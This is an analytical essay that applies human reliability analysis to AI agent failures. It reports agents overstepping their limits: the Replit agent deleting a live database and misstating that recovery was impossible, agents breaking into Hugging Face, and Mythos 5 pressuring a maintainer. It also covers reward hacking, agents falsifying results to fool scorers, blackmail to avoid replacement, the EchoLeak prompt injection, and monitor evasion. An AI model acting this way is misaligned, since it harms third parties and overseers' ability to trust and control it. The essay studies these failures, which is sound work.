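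The comparison is looser for norms. A mechanic may learn from colleagues that everyone skips an inspection, while a model learns from its training text how people usually do a job. Both may then follow custom instead of written policy. But a manager can change a crew's habits, whereas the company that deploys an agent usually can't retrain the model. The comparison is even looser for distraction. An interrupted mechanic forgets which bolts still need tightening. An agent's record of its earlier steps normally stays in its context, but irrelevant or cleverly framed text can weaken the effect of its instructions. In the "grandma attack", for example, a user puts a forbidden request inside a story about a grandmother.

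A mechanic becomes complacent after a hundred inspections that found nothing. In Bellay and colleagues' example of complacency in an agent, the agent names a basketball player's former team although more recent information is available. The agent could make this error on its first run, so remedies that keep inspectors alert, such as planting an occasional fault for them to find, would be useless. The category "lack of awareness" has a similar problem. In a mechanic it usually means failing to notice something or to foresee its consequences, but the proposed counterpart in an agent is outdated knowledge.

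The weakest match is assertiveness. In maintenance, a lack of assertiveness means seeing a problem and not speaking up, as when a junior mechanic doubts a senior's decision but stays silent. The table pairs this with irrelevant output, while the accompanying discussion pairs it with an agent that is ordered to destroy a green building and loses sight of an earlier instruction to spare orphanages. Neither has much to do with speaking up. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, would be a closer match.

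Causes outside the worker therefore carry over to agents much better than causes inside the worker. The same doubt applies to fatigue and stress, which Bellay and colleagues match to an overfull context and an environment that changes too fast for the model. This difference between outside and inside causes supports their preference for designing the system around the agent, since that depends only on the causes that transfer well. The alternative, which they call the person approach, is to look for a failing in the individual and respond with training or discipline.

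### Four functions from nuclear risk analysis

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow less from the human side, and more carefully. Their *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* takes its categories from the 2017 IDHEAS work by Xing and colleagues and sorts an agent's errors by the function that failed. They illustrate the four functions with a coding assistant that has to add payments through Stripe, an online payment service, to a web application:

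- **Observation:** the agent overlooks an endpoint, an address at which the application already receives requests, and plans to create a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it misunderstands what a subscription involves, so it doesn't realise that it has to write code to bill customers repeatedly.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made components carry a lower security risk.
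- **Action execution:** it writes the code without adequate error handling.

The observation, understanding and decision-making errors each lead to a wrong plan, so Reason would call them mistakes. The missing error handling is harder to classify, because the label "action execution" doesn't show whether the agent had planned to include it. Leaving it out was a lapse if the agent had planned it, and another mistake if it hadn't.

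It can also be hard to tell a failure of understanding from a bad decision. Some models that refuse a harmful request will comply when the user writes it in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Ezell and colleagues class this as a failure of understanding, because the model does not recognise the encoded text as malicious. But the model must have decoded the text to comply, so an analyst could equally class the compliance as a bad decision.

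According to Ezell and colleagues, these errors are the last step in a chain of causes that includes system and contextual factors. System factors, which stay the same from one use to the next, are the training data and human feedback, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Contextual factors vary with the job and include the task's definition, the tools, and the information the agent can reach. This scheme resembles HFACS, with training in place of organisational influences and a poor tool in place of poor visibility. Unlike HFACS, it has no separate level for supervision, though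 a user who gives an agent far more access than its task needs would seem to belong at that level.

Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. Copilot had access to a user's email and documents, and an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led it to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The contextual factor was the malicious text in an inbox that Copilot could read, and the system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the instructions nor stopped the data from leaving. The cognitive error remained uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To decide between these explanations, investigators would need the email as Copilot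 received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences. The public advisories contained none of these.

Microsoft didn't have to settle that question to know that an assistant with access to private documents should not act on commands from a stranger's email. The framework helped separate what was known from what was not. Ezell and colleagues claim little more for it. They explicitly do not assume that agents have human-like cognition, and they define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour.

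### Taxonomies built from agents' own failures

Other researchers have ignored human psychology and grouped agents' failures by what they find in records, usually traces, which are logs of everything an agent read, wrote and did during a run. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses traces to build MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of agents. Its three categories are poor specifications or system design, misalignment between the agents, and inadequate checking or stopping. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses traces from agents that research questions online or repair software, and divides their errors into those of reasoning, of planning and coordination, and of system execution.

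Several studies from 2026 use failures from real projects and products. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) starts with failures described in research papers and adds cases from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) also uses GitHub reports. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts public incident reports by what went wrong between the agent and the people affected. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) covers eight weeks of a single personal assistant's failures, and includes only those that no alarm or test revealed while they were happening.

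| Study | Evidence | Categories | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 traces | 14 | κ = 0.88 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 841 errors in 148 traces | 3 areas, with subtypes | reviewers changed 5.3–5.6% of the steps they checked |
| Li and colleagues | 397 cases from papers, 1,196 from GitHub | 65 | κ = 0.65 (GitHub) and 0.72 (papers) for failure type |
| Shah and colleagues | 385 faults from 40 projects | 34 | survey of 145 developers |
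| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents | 12 | κ = 0.74–0.93, depending on the category |
| Wu | 22 incidents | 5 | no independent annotators |

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 percent of cases and chance alone would give 50 percent, κ is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

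MAST's agreement score of 0.88 is weak evidence of how well a newcomer could apply its definitions. Although the score looks the most impressive for a whole taxonomy, it comes from 15 traces, after rounds in which the annotators discussed their disagreements. Li and colleagues ran a tougher test, in which a second annotator trained on separate cases and then labelled 230 failures without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement was respectable for a taxonomy of 65 types, though an early pilot had reached only about 0.3 to 0.4. Taxonomies of human error are also hard to apply consistently. Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock found in 2010 that air traffic controllers agreed poorly when they classified incidents with an Australian military version of HFACS.

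Many of the failures in these studies were not the agent's errors. In the GitHub cases of Li and colleagues, 47.5 percent of failures came from conditions outside the agent, and the most common single type, at 26.3 percent, was the failure of an external tool or service. The most common root causes that Shah and colleagues identified were mismatched data formats (28.0 percent) and changes in other software that the system relied on (21.9 percent). Li and colleagues show that an analyst has to separate these cases because failures with similar symptoms can need repairs in different places. For example, a tool call can fail because the agent invented an argument, because the service was down, or because the service returned garbled data and the agent never checked it.

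The counts also depend heavily on where researchers look. Planning failures made up 8.1 percent of the cases from papers and failures of external tools 2.8 percent, but planning failures made up only 0.7 percent of the cases from GitHub. A poor plan, unlike a broken tool, may not produce an error message that a programmer can report. In *TRAIL*, formatting errors and failures to follow instructions accounted for 353 of the 841 errors, or 42 percent. But Deshpande and colleagues had added constraints to the software repairs, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors, which probably raised that share.

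Collections of incidents don't count the jobs that went well, so an analyst can't calculate an error probability from them. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that their figures do not estimate how common any failure is in use. Deshpande and colleagues come closer to a rate in *TRAIL*. They found at least one error in 575 of 1,987 recorded steps (29 percent), but they chose the tasks for their difficulty, and the agents dated from early 2025.

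Categories of agent error are less stable than categories of human error. Albayaydh and colleagues merged more than sixty error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, and they concede that another team might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. When Li and colleagues compared their types with MAST, 63 percent of their GitHub cases belonged to types that MAST lacks, though each of MAST's 14 modes had a counterpart among theirs. Some modes also depend on how engineers have connected the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, require a shared process and don't arise when every agent keeps its own context. Rasmussen's levels still apply after four decades because the basic workings of human cognition haven't changed, whereas a taxonomy of agent errors may need revision whenever the usual agent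 design changes.

Even so, part of Reason's scheme reappears in these taxonomies. Li and colleagues separate planning failures, which resemble mistakes, from mismatches between plan and execution, which resemble slips. MAST has a "reasoning-action mismatch", which *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring agents, describes as an inconsistency between reasoning and behaviour. *TRAIL* includes an example in which the agent wrote that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. A person who did the equivalent would have made a textbook slip, but Deshpande and colleagues labelled the agent's error a tool selection error.

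Only 20 of Li and colleagues' 1,196 GitHub cases fall into the two types closest to slips and mistakes, though some of the other types, such as misuse of a tool, must also include slips and mistakes.

Latent conditions, faults that lie dormant until something triggers them, apply more fully to agents. Wu investigates what triggered, spread and concealed each failure. In one incident, a logging fault stored an error page in a file that should have contained news. The model then wrote an analysis of an imaginary "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine briefing. If this failure were classified by its final symptom, it would be called a hallucination, the usual word for made-up output, and a better model would seem to be the fix. Wu instead blames the system that fed the model an error page as if it were news, and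 recommends keeping error messages out of the model's input. About 70 percent of the silent failures Wu examined were discovered only when a person noticed something odd in the output.

### One incident, two kinds of label

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Fortune, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it manually.

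The public facts fit all four of Reason's categories:

| Type of error | What would have happened | Remedy aimed at this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The agent's plan was to change a test database, but its command went to the live one | Make the two databases impossible to confuse |
| Lapse | The freeze was no longer influencing the agent's output by that point | Repeat the freeze before every command |
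| Mistake | The agent treated empty query results as a sign that the database was already empty or broken | Return clearer results and require a check before any deletion |
| Violation | The agent's output still reflected the freeze, and it deleted the data anyway | Block the command, and train the model differently |

HFACS also covers the conditions surrounding the act. The agent could access the live database while doing development work, which was a precondition. Nobody had to approve a destructive command before it ran, which was a gap in supervision. Replit had released the product without reliable safeguards against such access or unapproved destructive commands, which was an organisational influence.

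Trace-based taxonomies are quicker to apply. In MAST, the deletion fits best under disobeying the task specification, which suggests clearer instructions or a step that checks each command against them. But Lemkin had reportedly told the agent repeatedly not to make changes, so clearer wording looks like a weak remedy. Wang and colleagues label the incident "insufficient control", meaning that the user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. This label suggests adding restrictions that hold whatever the agent does, and settings between full freedom and switching the agent off. The agent's wrong statement about recovery needs a separate label, and the closest in *TRAIL* would be a tool-related hallucination. With a reliable display of backup status, the user would not have to rely on the agent for this information.

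Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separation is the obvious remedy for a slip, but it would also have protected the data after a lapse, a mistake or a violation. The planning-only mode is the kind of intermediate control that Wang and colleagues say users lack. HFACS and the interaction-based label therefore lead to much the same immediate repairs, and Reason's distinctions add little. Those distinctions would matter more to the model's developer, because training the agent to respect instructions would not address the cause if it had lost track of the freeze.

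### Can an investigator find out what an agent intended?

Slips and mistakes differ only in whether the action matched the intention. An operator who closed the wrong valve can usually say which one they meant to close. The closest equivalent for an agent is the reasoning it writes before it acts, which sometimes reveals what it intended. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that wrote about how to cheat on a test before cheating on it. They also warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the action.

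A model's explanation of its answer can omit the cause of an error, as Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023. They gave models several worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models chose (A) more often and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. An investigator who relied on such an argument would diagnose a mistake in reasoning and overlook the misleading examples. Models trained to reason at length have the same weakness. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

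An explanation that an agent writes after an error is even weaker evidence of the cause. When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. HFACS includes a pilot's state of mind among its preconditions, so an investigator who took this reply literally might record panic there. But the model's training text contains many examples of people explaining disasters this way, so the model would be likely to give this answer whatever had caused the deletion.

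People's accounts of their own actions are not fully reliable either. In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. Most favoured pairs towards the right, and nobody named position as the reason. Accident investigators therefore compare testimony with recordings, instrument data and the layout of the workplace. This problem is not unique to agents, but in their case it removes much of the evidence that makes Reason's categories workable for people.

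One reply is to define the categories without reference to intention. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this by defining an "action mismatch" as an action that doesn't fit the stated purpose of the step before it. The case of the agent that announced a search but printed its task fits this definition, whether or not the announcement influenced the code. The label also suggests a remedy, which is to compare each command with the stated purpose before running it. Wang and colleagues likewise based their categories on evidence in the source reports rather than on inferred mental states. Ezell and colleagues defend their categories as a source of hypotheses for an investigator to test. Given the label "observation failure", an investigator would check whether the relevant file was in the agent's context, which is useful even if nothing in the model resembles human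 observation.

Labelling is difficult even with observable definitions. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that language models acting as judges disagreed about detailed causes even when given the same evidence and definitions. Bi and colleagues created cases with known answers by inserting failures, such as a needless loop or a premature stop, into successful runs. Their diagnostic tool was 28 to 54 percent accurate on these cases.

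Investigators of agent failures can put the same model back into the same situation many times, which accident investigators can't do with a person. If the Replit agent deleted the data in 30 of 100 reruns, but in none when the freeze instruction was repeated just before the command, the failure would resemble a lapse. If clearer query results prevented the deletion, it would resemble a mistake. If the agent still deleted the data with the instruction repeated and the results clear, the failure would be better described as a violation. The labels would then reflect which changes prevent the error, and investigators wouldn't have to trust the agent's account of its own behavior.

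This requires complete logs, the tools in their original state and access to the same model version, which is why Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep them. Any text added to the prompt, not only a reminder of the freeze, might have changed the agent's next command, so the investigator should also try reruns with an irrelevant reminder of the same length.

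## What if the agent breaks a rule on purpose?

If the Replit agent's deletion was a violation, human reliability analysis is less useful, because its methods estimate how often people fail at a task when they want it to succeed.

### Where human reliability analysis stops

The THERP handbook states this assumption explicitly. It covers operators who skip a step because they think it unnecessary or know a quicker way, but it excludes malevolent behaviour, meaning acts intended to do harm. One good reason to exclude saboteurs is that they can choose when to act. An operator who forgets to reopen a valve is about as likely to forget on one day as on another, but a saboteur would wait until the backup pump is out for repair. The analyst then can't multiply the two failure probabilities as if they were independent.

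Plants leave this problem to security analysts, who often use a formula of this kind:

$$R = P_A \times (1 - P_E) \times C$$

Here *R* is the risk, *P*<sub>A</sub> the probability of an attack, *P*<sub>E</sub> the probability that the protection system stops it, and *C* the damage if the attack succeeds. If a plant has never been attacked, analysts have no past attacks from which to estimate *P*<sub>A</sub>, so they often set it to 1 and ask only whether the protection system would stop an attack.

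Reason put several kinds of rule-breaking between honest error and sabotage. Routine violations are shortcuts that have become normal, such as signing a checklist without reading it because nobody objects. Necessary violations occur when people can't do the job without breaking the rules. In Reason's example, British railways forbade shunters to stand between wagons that were coming together, but some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, so the shunters stood there anyway. A manager can deal with a routine violation by enforcing the rule or dropping it. In the railway case, a manager could supply longer couplings. These remedies wouldn't stop a saboteur, who intends to cause damage.

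HRA covers some well-meant violations. ATHEANA's unsafe acts include "circumventions" of rules, and HEART's original list of error-producing conditions includes an incentive to use a more dangerous procedure, which can at most double the estimated probability of error.

### Reward hacking and how often it happens

Reward hacking means meeting the literal test of success while defeating its purpose. An agent told to repair a program until its tests pass might rewrite the tests. People do this too. When English hospitals had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside to delay the start of the four hours, as Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006.

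Cheating to pass a test fits best among Reason's violations. It resembles a necessary violation if there is no honest way to pass, and a routine one if the honest way takes longer. It isn't sabotage, because the damage is a by-product. But it can also be a mistake, if the prompt is only "make the tests pass" and the model treats that as the whole task. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model, after it had cheated, whether its solution matched the user's intentions, and it answered no all ten times. Answers given afterwards are weak evidence, but these make a simple misunderstanding less likely.

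In the same investigation, METR found reward hacking in 8 of o3's 1,087 runs on general software tasks (0.7 percent) and in 39 of 128 runs on research engineering tasks (30 percent). METR thought the rate was probably higher in the research tasks because agents could read the whole scoring program. If so, one feature of the working conditions raised the rate about fortyfold, though the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

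*ImpossibleBench*, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in October 2025, is a more controlled test. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the automatic tests so that they contradict the written description. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. On one set of software repairs, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time. When the researchers gave it an explicit option to stop and ask for human help, the rate fell to 9 percent. GPT-5 therefore cheated six times as often without that option, which is three times the factor HEART allows for a bad incentive. GPT-5 and o3 are old models by now, and newer models may cheat at different rates, but the conditions they work under will probably still affect how often they cheat.

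Reward hacking also distorts ordinary error rates, because an automatic scorer may count the hack as a success. If an agent passes 90 of 100 tasks, but 15 of those passes came from tampering with the tests, the scorer reports a failure rate of 10 percent when the actual rate is 25 percent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not be used to retrieve the flag. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports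 these figures. The investigation, conducted for METR, involved six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first said that they did so to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wanted to know about the scorer because they assumed in their reasoning that it would also check their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag.

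An AI system tagged the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged getting access to the scorer, or information about it, as a motive in 97 cases and as the main motive in about 60. It tagged getting solutions or other agents' records in 89 cases and helping other agents in 21. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully.

In their reasoning, the agents often described the attack as out of scope. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six records, and none did so. One agent justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it", which combines the excuses for a necessary violation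 and a routine one.

The investigators couldn't test these motives with reruns because they had no access to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal prototype not intended for release.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Reruns were possible after a second incident that month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was giving agents hacking challenges in a simulated network. The agents also had access to the real internet, and some safety filters were off. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious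 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Mythos 5's reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character who was part of the exercise. If that belief explained the attack, the failure was a mistake in Reason's sense, and better information should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned the model to the point just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. When they separately asked the model about the situation, after about four additions it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and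 was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", that fell to 3 of 25.

So a lack of information doesn't explain the attack, and a clear prohibition helped a lot but wasn't fully reliable. An operator who behaved this way would have committed a violation, but the model's behaviour is harder to classify because it kept producing reasons why the target was not real. It often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because they kept a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training for task completion encouraged it. People also talk themselves into believing that an inconvenient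 alarm is false, and Reason's distinction between mistake and violation is no clearer for them.

The same researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, to see how often each would attempt the last step of an attack on an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
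| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because it might not stay at zero if an attack became easier to carry out.

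The rate also depends greatly on the situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet and found three break-ins to real systems. That is about one in 47,000, compared with nine in 43 for Mythos 5 at AISI, though the models and tasks differed. A later search found a fourth case in records the first had missed. In all four cases the model had been told, wrongly, that it had no internet access, so the testers' instructions contributed to the error.

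### Does an agent act the same way in a test?

An error rate measured in tests predicts the rate in use only if the agent behaves alike in both. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of test runs as tests. The measured rate of misconduct is then

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1 - a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that this was a test. At these rates, a model that recognised half of its tests would resort to blackmail in 31 percent of them, and one that recognised nine tenths would do so in 11 percent, without being any safer in real use. The two groups of runs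 may have differed in other ways, so the eightfold gap does not isolate the effect of awareness.

This makes the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2 percent of AISI's simulated challenges, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall in attacks came from better conduct. Awareness can also raise the measured attack rate. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated, and a model that treats its surroundings as fake may attack more freely than it would if it treated them as real.

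To use the formula, an analyst needs to know how often a model recognises tests and how much that changes its conduct. Developers have published more about the frequency than about the effect. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of records showed internal signs that test awareness had shaped a choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Developers can study the effect by suppressing a model's internal signals of test awareness. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misconduct increased in some scenarios.

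Operators in a training simulator always know they are in one, but HRA still uses simulator data. This is reasonable for errors, because knowing it is a test doesn't tell them the right diagnosis. In an international study at the Halden simulator in Norway, 14 crews had to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. One crew failed to do so in time in the standard version, and seven failed in a version with misleading indications.

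Rule-breaking is more sensitive to being watched. In 2014, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used electronic soap dispensers to show that hospital staff cleaned their hands about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. People still break rules when they are watched, though. Robert Helmreich reported in 2000 that when observers rode in airline cockpits under a promise of confidentiality, 54 percent of the errors they recorded were violations.

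An analyst can allow for a bias like the one in the hospital if it stays fairly constant, and can check simulator results against plant records. But an agent's bias can change with every scenario and every new model version. Operators also don't mistake the real plant for the simulator, because the simulator is in a different room, whereas an agent gets text in both cases. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model treated ordinary internal work as a simulation in its reasoning 0.76 percent of the time.

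### Separate treatment, or better goals?

Many of these violations were arguably predictable responses to badly set goals. Both July incidents involved tasks without a proper solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that its misconfigured tasks had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods, and that it had not thought models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against social engineering. The agents at OpenAI expected a strict scorer and had no obvious way to report a broken task. A manager who followed Reason's advice would repair conditions like these before blaming the worker, and the experiments support that advice. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop cut its cheating by five sixths, and an explicit prohibition stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks. An analyst could treat solvable tasks, a way to stop and clear limits as performance shaping factors and measure their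 effects. Pressure may be another such factor, since Anthropic has linked an internal signal of "desperation" to cheating.

The comparison with the shunters holds only in part. They broke a rule to couple wagons, and the railway wanted the wagons coupled. Nobody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked, and an agent with an impossible task could have stopped. Employers also can't promise that every task will be solvable.

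Another argument for separate treatment is that skill usually reduces error, whereas in AISI's simulations the attack rate at first rose with capability. It rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, and from 0 to 7 to 32 percent across three OpenAI models. The later Anthropic models did not follow this pattern, possibly because they recognised the test.

The stronger argument is that an agent that breaks a rule on purpose may also get past the safeguard meant to catch it. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run out of 100 and a monitor misses one harmful act in 20. If the failures are independent, harm gets through once in 2,000 runs. But about 7 percent of the agents in the OpenAI records falsified some of the recorded results of their own actions, in small trials aimed at fooling the scorer. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's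 own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. If the reasoning that leads to a harmful act also gets it past the monitor, harm gets through closer to once in 100 runs. HRA can adjust for dependence between two failures, but its adjustments were not designed for a worker who is trying to defeat the check.

None of this is sabotage in Reason's sense, since the agents were trying to get a better score and the damage was incidental. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. But an agent that works around a monitor to get a better score defeats the monitor just as a saboteur would. It therefore makes sense to use measured rates for shortcuts that leave the safeguards alone, and the security analyst's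 assumption that *P*<sub>A</sub> is 1 for conduct that could disable them. UK AISI now applies the second standard to its own tests, which must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

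## Does an agent get tired?

Tired operators make more errors, and human reliability analysis accounts for this. SPAR-H counts fatigue under fitness for duty and multiplies the error probability by 5 when a person can still do the job but does it worse. Whaley and colleagues apply the same level to an operator who has a fever, is drowsy from cold medicine or is distracted by bad news. Event reports rarely record such causes, so analysts cite fatigue most often. The multiplier is the same whether the operator has been awake for 16 hours or 30. Griffith (2013), in *Inclusion of Fatigue Effects in Human Reliability Analysis*, objected that analysts mostly took multipliers from expert opinion, and developed a way to derive them from data on sleep deprivation.

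The NRC has since collected such data. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, reports that people who sleep less than five hours a night over a long period can make four times as many errors as people with normal sleep. Most studies also find more errors at night, though people who work shifts all year adapt better than those who occasionally work a night.

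Even well-rested people get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular jumps and report the occasional double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. Psychologists call this decline in performance the vigilance decrement. According to Xing and colleagues, detection errors start to rise after about 20 minutes of sustained attention and roughly double by 40 minutes.

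*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) explains that detections can fall for two reasons. The watcher may have become less able to tell a real signal from a false one, or may still see the difference but want stronger evidence before reporting it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that this demand for stronger evidence explains much of the decline. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) considers the cause unsettled after more than 75 years. HRA can still use the measured decline, because it depends more on the size of the effect than on its cause.

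### An agent at four in the morning

An agent has nothing that corresponds to time awake. Its weights don't change during a run, and a run started at four in the morning begins in the same state as one started at noon with the same prompt. If a scheduler starts a new run every minute to check a plant's pump readings, the 480th check of the night begins just as the first did. By then, a human operator doing the same job would have been missing things for hours.

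The time of day can still reach the model as text, because many prompts include the date and time. In December 2023 the developer Rob Lynch reported that GPT-4 Turbo wrote slightly shorter answers when the prompt gave a December date than when it gave a May date. Another researcher could not reproduce the result. If such effects exist, an engineer can remove them by leaving the date out of the prompt.

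Bellay and colleagues proposed the more serious candidate for agent fatigue, a context that fills up during a run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance often declines well before the window is full, which engineers call context rot. This decline can have several causes.

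### Missed information and irrelevant text

The best-known cause is that a model overlooks something in a long input. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions, each with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The model answered about 76 percent of the questions correctly when that document came first and about 54 percent when it was in the middle, slightly worse than with no documents. This "lost in the middle" effect is mostly of historical interest now, at least for simple look-ups.

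Longer inputs can worsen a model's performance even when it finds everything it needs. Yufeng Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that performance on mathematics, question answering and programming fell by 14 to 85 percent as inputs grew, though the models could still retrieve the relevant information perfectly. Performance also fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space. Adding blank pages to a procedure would be unlikely to make a human operator misread it.

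Irrelevant text can also cause errors, because the model may use it. Freda Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single irrelevant sentence in a school mathematics problem could make a model fail it. Chung and colleagues (2025), cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, ran a test much closer to an agent's work. They gave web agents tasks with later parts that depended on earlier ones, and inserted records of unrelated tasks in between. Success rates fell from 40–50 percent to below 10 percent, although the necessary information was still in the context. The agents mostly lost track of the original goal and got stuck in loops.

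In that test, the odds of failure rose at least sixfold, which is close to SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for a tired operator, but only by coincidence. The models date from early 2025 and newer ones would probably do better, whereas the effect of a sleepless night on people won't change.

### Errors that lead to more errors

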